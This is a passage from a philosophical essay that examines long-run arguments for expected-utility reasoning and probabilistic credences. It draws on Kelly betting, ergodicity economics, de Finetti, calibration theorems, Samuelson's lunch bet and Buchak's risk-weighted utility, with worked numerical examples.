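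Clara is also a problem for the pragmatic argument. If she had to divide her whole wealth between the two sides of the 60/40 bet at even money, she would put about 69% on the favourite. An observer who took her for a growth maximiser would conclude that her credence was 0.69, when it is 0.6. In *The Importance of Unlikely Events*, Eden, Samuelson and Steiner (2025) prove that, over long horizons, anyone with a utility function from a standard family that includes Clara's chooses the bets that Kelly's rule would recommend for a distorted distribution. The distortion is optimistic if the person is only moderately averse to risk and pessimistic if they are more averse. Nearly all of Clara's expected utility comes from runs in which she wins about 69% of her bets, and the chance of doing that well over 1,000 bets is less than one in fifty million. Eden and colleagues take no position on whether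 it is reasonable to base one's bets on such unlikely outcomes.

Kelly had partly anticipated the objection. He conceded that if the game stops after a set number of bets, the right stake depends on how the gambler values a fortune compared with being broke. But he insisted that he used the logarithm because it adds up over repeated bets, and that this had nothing to do with the value of money. This is a good reason for using logarithms to calculate growth, but it doesn't explain why anyone should want the most growth. Ben, who values money by its logarithm, would stake 20% on the 60/40 bet even if he could make it only once, and the forum post argues that the rule's appeal comes mostly from valuing money this way.

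Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, calls Samuelson's points theoretically correct and defends Kelly's rule by its results. He reports 1,000 simulated runs of 700 bets, each bet with an expected profit of 14%, starting from $1,000. Kelly's rule turned this into more than $100,000 in 166 runs, and staking half as much did so in only one. But Kelly's rule also left the bettor without a profit in 130 runs, compared with 46 for the smaller stakes, and in the worst run it left her with $18. Ziemba also quotes the economist Harry Markowitz, who thought that if one portfolio is almost sure to overtake another and stay ahead forever, we can surely say that it "does better" in the long run. Markowitz added that an investor with a finite life and bills to pay need not choose that portfolio, which concedes Samuelson's point.

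### Ergodicity economics

The physicist Ole Peters and his collaborators have revived the dispute by arguing that people should have been maximising growth all along. Peters and Adamou (2018), in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, discuss a fair coin that raises a gambler's wealth by 50% on heads and cuts it by 40% on tails. Expected wealth rises by 5% per toss. But one head and one tail multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so over time an individual gambler almost surely loses about 5% per toss. They call a quantity ergodic if its expected value equals its average over time, and wealth in this game is not ergodic. They object that an expected value averages over imagined possible worlds, while the gambler will live through only one of them.

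Their remedy is to find a function of wealth whose changes are ergodic and to maximise its average rate of change. If gains and losses are additive, as in the urn game, the function is wealth itself. If they are multiplicative, it is the logarithm of wealth. An expected-utility maximiser therefore does best over time only if her utility function happens to suit her circumstances.

Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) reply in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* that expected utility theory never needed wealth to be ergodic, because it ranks probability distributions and can do so for one person making one choice. They also give a case in which the growth rate is a very poor guide. A person starts with $10,000 and faces three rounds of one of two processes. The first divides her wealth by 1,000 every round. The second multiplies it by 10, except that with probability 1/10,000 it divides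 it by 10 to the power 200,000. The first has the higher growth rate but is certain to leave her with less than a cent. The second gives her $10 million with a probability above 99.9%. Over enough rounds, the rare loss would occur and the first process would leave her with more, so the example is consistent with Peters's mathematics. But it shows that a person's whole life can be far too short for the long-run result to apply.

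Peters and Adamou consider their theory testable because it predicts that people will become more or less cautious when the rule governing changes in their wealth is altered. Meder and colleagues found such a shift in an experiment, *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*. Their subjects chose roughly as if they had logarithmic utility when gains and losses multiplied their wealth, and linear utility when gains and losses were added to it. Discussing an early version of the paper, Doctor and colleagues objected that the experimenters paid out on only ten randomly chosen rounds of 312 but analysed each choice as if it stood alone. They also suggested that multiplied gambles are harder to assess, which could make people more cautious for a different reason.

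The harshest critic is Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*. He shows that in a standard problem of dividing money between a risky and a safe asset, ergodicity economics gives the same recommendation as expected utility theory with logarithmic utility. He admits that this prediction can be tested, which is hard to reconcile with calling the theory pseudoscience. His better objection is that the growth rate of wealth doesn't tell people who earn and spend over a lifetime how much spending in youth is worth compared with spending in middle age or retirement, and they need to decide this to plan.

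## What can a bettor secure when the frequencies are unknown?

By the strong law of large numbers, Anna's average winnings converge to their expected value "with probability 1". Someone who does not yet accept that credences should obey the probability axioms can ask what kind of probability this is. If it is a credence, the argument assumes Anna already has the kind of credences it was meant to justify. If it is an objective chance, like the proportion of red balls in the urn, she has to know it to work out a price.

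The law also doesn't help her choose between probabilities, since someone who starts with 0.6 for red is as certain of her break-even price as someone who starts with 0.7. In *Long-run arguments for maximizing expected utility*, Schwarz assumes, as a premise of his own long-run argument, that the bettor has a probability distribution over the outcomes of all her decisions taken together.

Despite the circularity, a person with probabilistic credences can use the law to check that maximising expected winnings serves her aim. But the law can't give someone who lacks such credences a reason to have them. Some guarantees hold even if Anna now faces an urn whose contents she doesn't know, and someone may be changing them between draws.

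### Reichenbach's wager

In *The Pragmatic Justification of Induction*, the German philosopher Hans Reichenbach accepted David Hume's argument that nobody can prove the future will resemble the past, but he thought Hume had demanded too much of a justification. A doctor may not know whether an operation will save a patient, but if she knows that nothing else could, she has enough reason to operate. Reichenbach wanted to defend induction in the same way, as a method that will work if any method does.

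He thought the aim of induction was to find the limits of frequencies. His method, which philosophers call the straight rule, is to use the frequency observed so far as the estimate of the limit, and to revise that estimate as more results come in. If 7 of the first 10 balls are red, Anna estimates that the limit is 0.7.

This works because of the definition of a limit, and the reasoning involves no probabilities. If the frequency of red tends to a limit p, then for any positive margin ε there is some draw after which the observed frequency stays within ε of p. From then on, Anna's estimate is within ε of the break-even price for the series as a whole.

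The frequency may have no limit. Suppose the urn produces 1 red ball, then 2 black, 4 red, 8 black, with each run twice as long as the last. The frequency of red swings between about one third and two thirds forever. The straight rule fails here, yet anyone who spots the pattern can predict every draw. Reichenbach could reply that this person's predictions form their own series, with a success frequency of 1, and that the straight rule would find that limit. He says something similar about clairvoyants, whose methods we could come to trust only by checking them inductively.

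The vindication does little to help someone who has to bet soon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hans Reichenbach* notes that, without further assumptions, nothing follows about how fast the frequency converges. Infinitely many other rules also converge to the limit. Anna could add any correction to the observed frequency, as long as the correction eventually shrinks to zero and the estimate stays between 0 and 1. Reichenbach admitted this but thought the choice "not of a great relevance", since all these rules eventually lead to the same value, and he recommended the straight rule as the least risky. In *On Vindicating Induction* (1963, online 2022), Wesley Salmon tried to eliminate the rival rules by arguing that they lead to contradictions when people describe the same evidence in different languages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy judges that he failed.

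A correction could stay large for the first 10¹⁰⁰ draws. With the known urn, the variance np(1 − p) ruled out such delays, but that formula assumes independent draws, each with chance p, so Anna can't use it here.

### Prices that ignore order

De Finetti began with the bettor's credences. Suppose Anna thinks the order of the draws doesn't matter. She would pay the same for a ticket on "red, then black" as for one on "black, then red", and her credence in any sequence depends only on how many reds and blacks it contains. Credences like this are called exchangeable.

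De Finetti proved that if Anna's credences are probabilistic and exchangeable, and remain so however long the series gets, her credence in any particular sequence with k reds in n draws has the form

c = ∫₀¹ θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ μ(dθ).

The expression inside the integral is the probability of the sequence if the draws are independent and each has chance θ of being red. The integral averages this probability over all values of θ, weighted by μ. So Anna prices her tickets as if the draws had a fixed but unknown chance of being red and μ represented her credences about that chance.

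In *De Finetti's Gambit*, Schwarz (2025) sketches a proof in which the n draws are the start of a much longer series of N draws. Given the total number of reds in the long series, Anna regards every arrangement of them as equally likely. She therefore treats the first n draws like balls taken, without replacement, from an urn of N balls that contains a known number of reds. If N is far larger than n, removing n balls hardly changes the proportions, so the draws are almost independent, each with the same chance of red. Averaging over her credences about the total number of reds gives the formula in the limit as N grows.

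The series has to be extendable. If an urn holds one red and one black ball and someone draws both, Anna's credences are exchangeable, but she is certain that the two balls will differ. No mixture of fixed chances would make her certain of that.

If μ spreads its weight evenly over all values of θ, Anna's credence that the next ball is red, after k reds in n draws, is (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule. She begins at 50p, moves to about 67p after 7 reds in 10 draws, and is just below 70p after 700 in 1,000.

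De Finetti did not believe in objective chances. On his view, Anna's apparent opinions about the chance of red are only a way of describing the symmetry in her credences about the draws. Even if we accept this view, the theorem doesn't remove the circularity, because it starts from probabilistic credences. Exchangeability is also a substantive opinion about the world, and a poor one if the colours alternate. Nor does exchangeability require Anna to learn from the draws. If μ puts all its weight on 0.6, her price stays at 60p however many red balls she sees. Schwarz suggests that some starting distributions are irrational, but that is a further norm, which the theorem does not supply.

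### A guarantee for every sequence

We can also treat Laplace's rule as a way of betting and ignore where it came from. Suppose Anna has to divide her whole wealth between red and black before every draw, as in the game where Kelly's rule is to match the probabilities. After k reds in n draws, she puts (k + 1)/(n + 2) of her wealth on red and the rest on black.

Each draw multiplies her wealth by the odds and by her share on the colour that comes up. For the sequence red, red, black, those shares are 1/2, 2/3 and 1/4. In general, when the first red ball comes up, the numerator of her share on red is 1. It is 2 for the second red ball, and so on up to k. The black balls work the same way, and the denominators are 2, 3, …, n + 1. Whatever the order, the product of her shares after n draws with k reds is

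k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)! = 1/[(n + 1)·C(n, k)],

where C(n, k) = n!/[k!(n − k)!] is the number of sequences with k reds in n draws.

Compare her with a rival who puts the same fraction q on red every time. His product is qᵏ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, which is largest when q = k/n, a fraction he could choose only in hindsight. The odds cancel, so the ratio of his wealth to hers is

(n + 1) · C(n, k)(k/n)ᵏ(1 − k/n)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

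Everything after the factor n + 1 is one term in the binomial expansion of (k/n + (1 − k/n))ⁿ. The terms are nonnegative and sum to 1, so this one is at most 1. Anna's wealth is therefore at least 1/(n + 1) of the wealth that the best constant fraction would have produced, on every sequence and at any odds. The proof uses only algebra, so it doesn't require the draws to be independent or even to have probabilities.

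For 1,000 draws, the factor is 1,001, so her growth rate falls short of the rival's by at most ln(1,001)/1,000 ≈ 0.0069, or about 0.7% per draw. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, show that she falls short by this maximum if every ball is red, since the rival then stakes everything on red. She can do much better on other sequences. If 700 balls are red, her wealth is smaller than his by a factor of about 28. At even money, her growth rate is then 0.0790 and his is 0.0823.

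Anna isn't guaranteed a profit. If 500 of the 1,000 balls are red and the odds are even, a rival who bets the best constant fraction, a half, ends with exactly what he started with, while Anna turns £1 into about 4p. If the colours alternate, someone who notices can double their money on every draw, but Anna's guarantee only compares her with people who always bet the same fraction.

The rule (k + ½)/(n + 1) has a better worst-case guarantee than Laplace's. It falls short by a factor of at most 2√n, which is about 63 for 1,000 draws. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi also show that every method falls short on some sequence by a factor of roughly √(πn/2), or about 40 for 1,000 draws.

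Anna can get the same results as Laplace's rule without estimating anything. She spreads her first pound evenly over all the fractions q from 0 to 1 and keeps betting each portion at its own fraction. Her total wealth is the evenly weighted average of the wealth from each q, which equals the wealth from Laplace's rule after every draw. *Cover meets Robbins while Betting on Bounded Data* (2026) uses the same method for outcomes that can take any value within fixed bounds. So someone whose credences about an unknown chance are evenly spread places the same bets as someone who has no opinion about the draws and divides her money among simple strategies in this way.

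### The law of large numbers as a game

In *Probability and Finance* (2001), Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk formulated the law of large numbers using a bettor instead of a probability distribution. Before each ball is drawn, a forecaster sets a price for a ticket on red. A sceptic then buys or sells as many tickets as he likes, provided that no outcome could put him in debt. He has a strategy that risks only his first pound and makes his wealth grow without limit unless the average difference between the outcomes (1 for red, 0 for black) and the prices tends to zero.

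The strategy is simple. Let xᵢ be the gain from buying one ticket on draw i, which is the outcome minus the price, and let Sₙ be the sum of these gains over n draws. Before each draw, the sceptic buys ε tickets for every pound he has, where ε is at most ½. His wealth is multiplied by 1 + εxᵢ each time. Since ln(1 + t) ≥ t − t² when t is at least −½, the logarithm of his wealth after n draws is at least

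εSₙ − ε²n.

When the average gain Sₙ/n is more than 2ε, this is more than ε²n, so his wealth has no upper limit if that keeps happening as n grows. If prices are too high, he can gain by selling tickets. He doesn't know in advance which side or which ε will work, so he divides his first pound among buying and selling strategies with ε = ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. *Game-theoretic versions of strong law of large numbers for unbounded variables* uses a similar strategy, with smaller and smaller stakes, for unbounded outcomes. The bettor can't always succeed in that setting, because *Kolmogorov's strong law of large numbers in game-theoretic probability* (2013) gives a counter-strategy for whoever chooses the outcomes when their permitted variances grow too fast.

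The gains can be large after finitely many draws. Suppose the forecaster keeps the price at 60p and 700 of 1,000 balls are red. A buyer who takes one ticket per draw wins £100. A sceptic who starts with £1, reinvests and uses Laplace's rule ends with about £87 million.

Here "unless the sceptic grows rich without limit" replaces "with probability 1". The two are closely related. *Tight Concentrations and Confidence Sequences from the Regret of Universal Portfolio* (2021) recounts Jean Ville's 1939 proof that an event has probability zero exactly when a bettor can gain infinite wealth if it happens. Statisticians now use this result to test hypotheses. They bet against a hypothesis at odds that would be fair if it were true, and treat a large gain as evidence that it is false. Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf report a proof that an optimal bet for this purpose always exists.

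This removes the circularity from the theorem, but applying the theorem is still partly circular. To conclude that the frequency will match the prices, we have to assume that nobody will become enormously rich by betting against them. We have no reason to assume that if the forecaster knows nothing about the urn. If Anna is the one posting prices, she learns that either they will agree with the outcomes on average or a clever opponent with £1 could win any amount from her, but she doesn't learn which price to post next.

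### Why the long run leaves today's price open

Many different initial credences lead to the same price. In the following table, three people price a ticket on the next ball while 70% of the balls come up red. The third was strongly convinced at first that about 90% would be red.

| Reds so far | (k + 1)/(n + 2) | (k + ½)/(n + 1) | (k + 900)/(n + 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None drawn yet | 50p | 50p | 90p |
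| 7 of 10 | 66.7p | 68.2p | 89.8p |
| 700 of 1,000 | 70.0p | 70.0p | 80.0p |
| 70,000 of 100,000 | 70.0p | 70.0p | 70.2p |

If all three use these prices as betting fractions, each one's shortfall per draw against the best constant fraction tends to zero on every sequence. So someone who judges them only by this limit can't say that 90p was a worse opening price than 50p.

Early bets don't even have to follow a rule. Anna could throw away 99% of her money in the first week and use Laplace's rule from then on, and her growth rate in the limit would be the same as if she had used it from the start.

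Finite guarantees are more demanding. If Anna insists on staying within a factor of n + 1 after every draw, then after the first draw she must be within a factor of 2 of someone who staked everything on the right colour. This fixes her first bet, because she has to put at least half her money on red and at least half on black. But the aim of winning a lot doesn't require the factor n + 1. If she would accept 2(n + 1), her first share on red can be anything from a quarter to three quarters, as long as she then follows Laplace's rule. Over 1,000 draws, this lowers her average logarithmic growth by at most another 0.0007 per draw. Someone who wants to win as much as possible over many bets may find that too small to care about, yet accepting it leaves her first price open over a range of 50p.

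### Calibration without knowledge

Perhaps we should judge credences by their record. One measure of that record is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. But a person can achieve calibration without knowing anything about the world, even though it seems to require such knowledge.

A bettor can't guarantee that her forecasts will match the frequencies if she uses a fixed method that others can predict. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008) describes David Oakes's argument that every such method fails on some sequence. Suppose it rains exactly when the method gives rain a probability below ½. Then the frequency of rain is 100% on days with forecasts below ½ and 0% on the other days.

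Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster can escape this if she may randomise. Dai and Fishelson (2026) describe a version of the game in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$*. An adversary picks each day's weather knowing the forecaster's method and all her past forecasts, but not the forecast she has just drawn at random. For each probability she announces, we take the difference between the number of rainy days on which she announced it and the number it would lead us to expect, and we add up the sizes of these differences. Foster and Vohra showed that she can keep the expected total over T days to the order of T^(2/3), so the expected error per day tends to zero whatever the adversary does. The only probabilities this result relies on are those she uses to randomise. Dai and Fishelson have lowered the exponent to about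 0.663.

A later proof by Sergiu Hart makes the result easier to understand. If the forecaster knew the probability with which the adversary would choose rain, she could announce it, rounded to one of a limited set of numbers, and her forecasts would be close to calibrated. She would therefore have a good reply to any strategy she knew the adversary was using. The minimax theorem of game theory then implies that she has a single random strategy that does as well against all of them, without knowing which one the adversary is using.

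In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) conclude that calibration is the wrong test of expertise. In their example, it rains every other day. One forecaster alternates between 100% and 0%, and another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but only the first can tell which days will be wet. The Bali forecaster who said 0.7 every day didn't distinguish wet days from dry ones either, although she had to know how often it rains in Bali. Foster and Hart also show how to repair poor calibration mechanically, by replacing each forecast with the frequency of rain on earlier days that had the same forecast. If it rained on 40% of the days when a forecaster said 70%, her next 70% should be read as 40%. No such mechanical repair exists for a forecaster who can't tell wet days from dry ones.

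Calibration still has some practical value. Foster and Hart (2026) prove in *Proper Calibeating* that it is equivalent to this guarantee: if a person always chooses the best action according to the forecasts, then in the long run, on the days with any given forecast, she could not have done noticeably better on average by always taking some other action. The guarantee holds for every bounded utility function. As with Laplace's rule, the comparison is undemanding. Someone who hears 50% every day and can buy a ticket on rain for 60p will rightly never buy one, while her neighbour, who has noticed that it rains every other day, makes 40p each time it rains.

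Calibration is also poor evidence of what a forecaster believes. A forecaster who follows Foster and Vohra's method may roll a die to choose between announcing 0.3 and 0.4, and she can be well calibrated in the long run even though neither number was ever her credence.

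## Why should the long run matter to someone who bets once?

In 1878 the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce described a choice that could be made only once. A man must draw one card from one of two packs. One pack holds twenty-five red cards and one black card, and the other holds twenty-five black cards and one red card. A red card would send him to eternal happiness, and a black card to eternal misery. Futility Closet's *Single Cases* (2013) quotes Peirce's verdict that "it would be folly to deny" that the man ought to prefer the pack with more red cards.

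Peirce found this hard to reconcile with his own account of probability. He thought a probability was a fact about how often one kind of event goes with another, so "25 in 26" describes a long series of draws, but this man will draw only once. If he picks the favourable pack and gets its one black card, it won't help him to know how the rest of the series would have gone.

Peirce concluded that a logical person can't care only about himself. Suppose 26,000 people face the same choice. About 25,000 will be happy for ever if they all take the favourable pack, compared with about 1,000 if they all take the other. Someone who identifies with the whole group therefore has a reason to take the favourable pack. Any finite group might be unlucky, so Peirce asked us to identify with a community that has no limit. He still thought the point worth making when he reread the essay a generation later.

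This seems to me to give the wrong reason. A man who cares about nobody else would be just as foolish to choose the mostly black pack, because of the danger to himself.

David Papineau (2008) draws the opposite conclusion from a more ordinary case. A reader had asked him about a game that costs $2 and pays $6 if a die lands on six. The average payout is $1, so anyone who plays often will probably lose money, but the reader wondered why that should matter to someone who plays once. Papineau answers that it doesn't. Even over many games, a loss is only probable, and saying that we should avoid what will probably lose assumes the principle in question. Playing infinitely many games doesn't help, because even probability 1 is not certainty. Papineau also imagines a "feckless fellow" who needs money now and has no concern for tomorrow. He should bet with the odds too, but talk of the long run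 couldn't persuade him. So Papineau takes it as a basic principle of rationality, with no further justification, that probabilities should guide our choices.

I think he is right about the feckless fellow. But his principle doesn't help someone who doubts that she should have probabilistic credences, because it only covers what to do with probabilities once she has them. Dutch book arguments also don't depend on repeating the bet, and they are at least meant to give her a reason to have such credences. A defender of the long-run argument can still point out that someone who makes a particular bet only once will make thousands of other decisions.

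### Many different decisions

In *Long-run arguments for maximizing expected utility*, Schwarz extends this to decisions that can all be different. Let Uᵢ be the utility Anna gets from her i-th decision, and let T = U₁ + … + Uₙ be her total. The expected value of T is the sum of the expected utilities of the options she chose. If the outcomes are independent, the variances add up too, as they did for the urn. Under some further conditions, the central limit theorem implies that T has roughly a normal distribution (the bell curve) with that mean and variance, and the Berry–Esseen theorem bounds the error of this approximation for a given n.

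Suppose Anna faces 400 decisions. In each, the option with the highest expected utility is better on average by 1 unit than what she would otherwise choose, but luck makes the difference vary with a standard deviation of 10. She would hardly notice the advantage in any one decision. Over all 400, the total advantage averages 400 units with a standard deviation of 200, so the chance that she ends up worse off is about 2%. Over 1,600 decisions, that chance falls to about one in 30,000.

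The philosopher Alexander Pruss, the reader who objected that the law of large numbers concerns averages rather than totals, had worked out a troubling case on his own blog. In *Expected utility maximization* (Pruss 2022), a bettor can give up half a unit of utility on day n for a 1/2ⁿ chance of winning 2ⁿ units. The expected prize is 1 unit every day, so by expected utility she should always take the bet. But the chances of winning, ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …, have a finite sum, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma she will almost surely win only finitely many times, and after her last win she will lose half a unit every day forever.

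Her average result in this game tends to a loss of half a unit a day, so the law of large numbers fails. With smaller sums, the law can hold while her total loss still grows without limit. Suppose she pays 1/(2n) units on day n for a 1/n² chance of winning n units. Each bet has a positive expected profit of 1/(2n), and her average loss per day tends to zero, as the law requires. But she again wins only finitely often, and her payments of ½ + ¼ + ⅙ + … add up to more than any finite amount. If she plays from day 101 to day 1,000,000, her expected profit is about 4.6 units, but she has an over 99% chance of losing about 4.6 units.

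Schwarz first replies that his conditions exclude such cases. They do, because rare and enormous prizes supply nearly all the variance. He adds that people lead finite lives, so what matters is whether their total winnings will probably be close to the expected value. Under his conditions, the difference will probably be small relative to the total.

Pruss has a good answer to the first reply. Schwarz needs a principle to get from "this policy almost surely wins in the end" to "this policy is rational". If that principle is sound, it also rules out expected-utility maximisation in Pruss's games, and if it isn't, the argument doesn't work in the ordinary cases either. Schwarz grants that perhaps we shouldn't always maximise expected utility, and says his aim was to show that a good rule would give the same results as expected-utility maximisation where his conditions hold.

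Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, reaches a similar conclusion in a case she calls Pascal's Hell. Satan offers to toss a coin every fifty years. Tails means fifty years of torture for everyone on Earth, and heads means a thousand googolplex happy planets. (A googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros.) The chance that the coin lands heads even once in 20 million tosses is one in a googolplex. The prize is large enough that accepting has the higher expected utility, but a policy of accepting will almost certainly produce a billion years of torture and no happy planets. Kosonen concludes that anyone who recommends whatever policy is overwhelmingly likely to be best must sometimes recommend against maximising expected utility.

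This problem doesn't affect ordinary bets for a pound, but it does affect the choice Peirce's man faces. He must choose between eternal happiness and eternal misery, and the stakes are so much larger than in all his other decisions that those decisions can't average out the result. Schwarz's argument therefore doesn't cover the case in which the right choice seemed most obvious.

### Samuelson's lunch bet

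In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), Samuelson attacked the idea that repeating a risky bet makes it acceptable. He had offered some colleagues at lunch a coin-toss bet in which they would win $200 or lose $100. One refused because he would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain, but said he would accept a hundred such bets. A hundred bets have an expected profit of $5,000, and the chance of losing money overall, by winning 33 or fewer, is about one in 2,300.

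Samuelson called this a fallacy of large numbers. He proved that someone who maximises expected utility must refuse the series if he would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he could reach during it. The proof works backwards from the last bet. However the first 99 bets turn out, he would rather skip the hundredth, so he prefers 99 bets to 100. By the same reasoning he prefers 98 to 99, and so on down to none. Samuelson thought people make a related mistake when they think an insurer reduces its risk by insuring more ships. The risk per ship falls, but each new ship adds to what the insurer might have to pay.

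The condition about wealth is demanding. One function that meets it is U(w) = −e^(−0.005w), where w is wealth in dollars. Each bet multiplies expected utility by

½e^(−1) + ½e^(0.5) ≈ 1.008,

which makes a negative number slightly worse. A hundred independent bets multiply it by 1.008 a hundred times over, or by about 2.3 in all. But a person with this utility function would also refuse a coin toss that cost him $139 on tails and paid him a trillion dollars on heads. Few people are that cautious.

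The colleague may instead have counted every dollar below his present wealth two and a half times as heavily as a dollar above it. The single bet would then be worth ½ × 200 − ½ × 250 = −25 to him, so he should refuse it. Two bets would leave him $400 up with probability ¼, $100 up with probability ½, and $200 down with probability ¼, which is worth 100 + 50 − 125 = +25, so he should accept them. These choices are consistent because he would also accept a single bet once he was $100 ahead, and so doesn't meet Samuelson's condition.

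### Does the long run leave room for caution?

In expected utility theory, caution about money has to come from the shape of the utility function. Lara Buchak has proposed a theory in which a person can value every dollar equally and still be cautious. Her formula, as Wilkinson explains in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, starts with the worst outcome u₁ and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of getting at least that much:

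REU = u₁ + Σ (uⱼ − uⱼ₋₁) · r(probability of at least uⱼ), with the sum running from j = 2.

REU stands for risk-weighted expected utility. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. Buchak suggests that r(p) = p² is a reasonable attitude for a cautious person, and with it Samuelson's bet is worth

−100 + 300 × (½)² = −25.

Two bets are worth −12.5, but three are worth

−300 + 300 × [(⅞)² + (½)² + (⅛)²] ≈ +9,

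and a hundred are worth about $4,150. Since each dollar has the same value to her, this person refuses a single bet at every level of wealth and still accepts the hundred. Samuelson's proof doesn't apply to her, because she doesn't maximise expected utility.

His backward reasoning still causes her trouble if she can drop out. After 99 bets, she faces a single bet and will refuse it. If she foresees this, the 99th bet is effectively her last, so she will refuse it too, and the same reasoning leads her to refuse every earlier bet. She ends up with nothing, although the full series was worth $4,150 to her.

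The philosopher Johanna Thoma recommends resolute choice, which means choosing the best plan for the whole series of bets and sticking to it. But a person who does this will take each favourable bet she is offered, just as if she didn't mind risk. Thoma concluded in 2019 that for small gambles Buchak's theory is no real alternative to maximising expected value.

In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao extends the argument to moral choices. He imagines an official who can save 400 of 1,000 infected people for certain, or take an even chance of saving all of them or none. Many people would choose the certain 400. If officials face a hundred such choices and always take the gamble, there is a 2.8% chance that they save no more lives than they would by always playing it safe. Stephen Ross proved that any expected-utility maximiser will accept a long enough series of independent,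 favourable gambles, provided the series is well behaved and her utility doesn't fall exponentially as losses grow. Zhao infers that nearly everyone should want the option with the higher expected value to be chosen every time.

Zhao's second argument is for a person who will face only a few such choices. It holds that such a person should follow the rule she would want everyone to follow, since she can't justify making an exception for herself. This is close to Peirce's appeal to an unlimited community, but it rests on fairness instead of logic. It may well persuade an official responsible for other people's lives. It is less persuasive for someone betting her own money, because nobody else is worse off if she plays safe.

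Zhao concedes that his argument from resolute choice fails for someone near the end of her life, who has too few decisions left, and for a decision whose stakes far outweigh those of all the others. Wilkinson thinks such cases are a large part of why we want a decision theory. A politician may decide only once whether to go to war, and most people choose a career only a few times. Repetition also never makes a cautious person indifferent between two options with the same expected value.

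He also shows that the long run can require thousands of repetitions. Suppose a donor can cure one person of blindness for certain, or take a one-in-a-hundred chance of curing 101. The gamble has the higher expected number of cures, 1.01 rather than 1. If her utility is the square root of the number she cures, she should prefer the gamble only when she will repeat it more than 2,540 times. If it is the logarithm of one more than that number, she needs about 5,060 repetitions.

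For Buchak's theory with r(p) = p², Wilkinson says that eleven repetitions are enough, which looks like a slip. By the formula, eleven gambles are worth only about 1.1 cures, compared with 11 for the safe option. Squaring the probabilities amounts to running the whole series twice, independently, and counting only the worse result. With the normal approximation, the gamble beats the safe option only after about 320,000 repetitions. The correct figure supports his conclusion better than eleven does, since nobody makes that many donations.

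How much caution remains over repeated bets therefore depends on the bets. Samuelson's bet has an expected profit half as large as the possible loss, and three rounds are enough for Buchak's cautious bettor to accept it. The donor's gamble has an advantage of only 1% and a huge spread of outcomes. Anna's £1 tickets resemble Samuelson's bet when the price is far from her break-even price and the donor's gamble when it is close. A cautious person who bets a few hundred times may reasonably refuse to deal at prices near 70p, so we can't tell exactly where her break-even price is from her choices.

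### Numbers for things that happen once

All these calculations start from probabilities. In the urn we can find them by counting balls, but nobody can count the cases in which people land on Mars before 2050. Scott Alexander defends giving a number anyway in his Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. One of his reasons is clarity. A space agency might plan differently for a 5% chance than for a 25% chance, and an expert who is only allowed to say "unlikely" can't tell the agency which to plan for.

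Alexander's other main reason is a long-run argument. Samotsvety, a team of leading forecasters, might say there is a 17% chance that a president will be impeached. He argues that an oil trader who expects impeachment to move prices would do better over time by using Samotsvety's numbers than by guessing or by adding 5% to each of them. The impeachment happens once or not at all, but the trader uses many forecasts, and the team's are well calibrated. As in Schwarz's argument, these forecasts can be about entirely different events.

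Ben Chugg and Vaden Masrani replied in a podcast episode, Increments' *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability* (2024). They say they aren't defending frequentism, the view that probabilities are frequencies. Among other things, they distinguish marginal guarantees, which cover the average over all questions, from conditional guarantees, which cover questions of a particular kind. Suppose a team says 17% on fifty political questions and fifty sporting ones, and 17 of the events happen, all of them political. Like the Bali forecaster, the team is perfectly calibrated overall, but the political events happened 34% of the time, and a trader who used only the political forecasts would have lost by trusting them. This is the reference-class problem again. A good overall record is still some evidence, and the trader can check the political forecasts separately if there are enough of them.

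*Contra Scott Alexander on Probability* also objects to using 50% both for "equally likely" and for having no idea. Alexander had argued that this is harmless because the number describes the balance between the outcomes, which is the same for a fair coin and a coin with an unknown bias, and we can always ask how much someone knows. He is right about a single bet, since a ticket on either coin is worth 50p, but wrong about a series. After seven heads in ten tosses, the price for the fair coin should stay at 50p, while someone who uses Laplace's rule for the other coin should raise it to about 67p. Peirce had already insisted that a state of belief needs two numbers, one for the probability and one for the amount of knowledge behind it.

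Alexander goes further and says that someone who knows nothing about a question should answer 50%. Peirce also objected to this. If we know nothing about the hair colour of Saturn's inhabitants, we would have to give a probability of ½ to each of two separate ranges of colour, and also ½ to the larger range that contains both. But by the addition rule, the larger range should get at least 1.

Chugg would rather judge a forecaster's arguments than trust a track record. He writes in *All of ben_chugg's Comments + Replies* that good arguments stand on their own, whatever the forecaster's past luck. This is sound advice when the forecaster gives arguments and the listener can assess them, but the oil trader often has only the number.

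The deeper disagreement is about whether we must have such numbers at all. Masrani, in *A response to the EA forum (part 2/4)*, treats a probability as an assumption that is useful for some purpose. We give a die a 1/6 chance of landing on four because this works, and we might choose another number if someone dropped the die in sand. We can judge the assumption by how reasonable it is and how well it serves its purpose, using data where there are any. But he rejects the demand that a rational person attach a number to every belief.

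Alexander thinks that refusing to call Samotsvety's 17% a probability is a quibble, and he offers to call it a "shmrobability" instead, as long as people use it in exactly the same way. Masrani could accept that offer for the oil trader, who has a purpose and a record to check. But using a shmrobability of 17% to trade oil doesn't commit the trader to being 17% confident of anything, and a person with no bet to make and no record to consult still has no number to use.

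## What does the Dutch book theorem prove?

Long-run arguments are hard to apply to a person who bets only once, and they require probabilities or frequencies to calculate average winnings. The Dutch book argument avoids both problems by using a guaranteed loss in a single round instead of average winnings.

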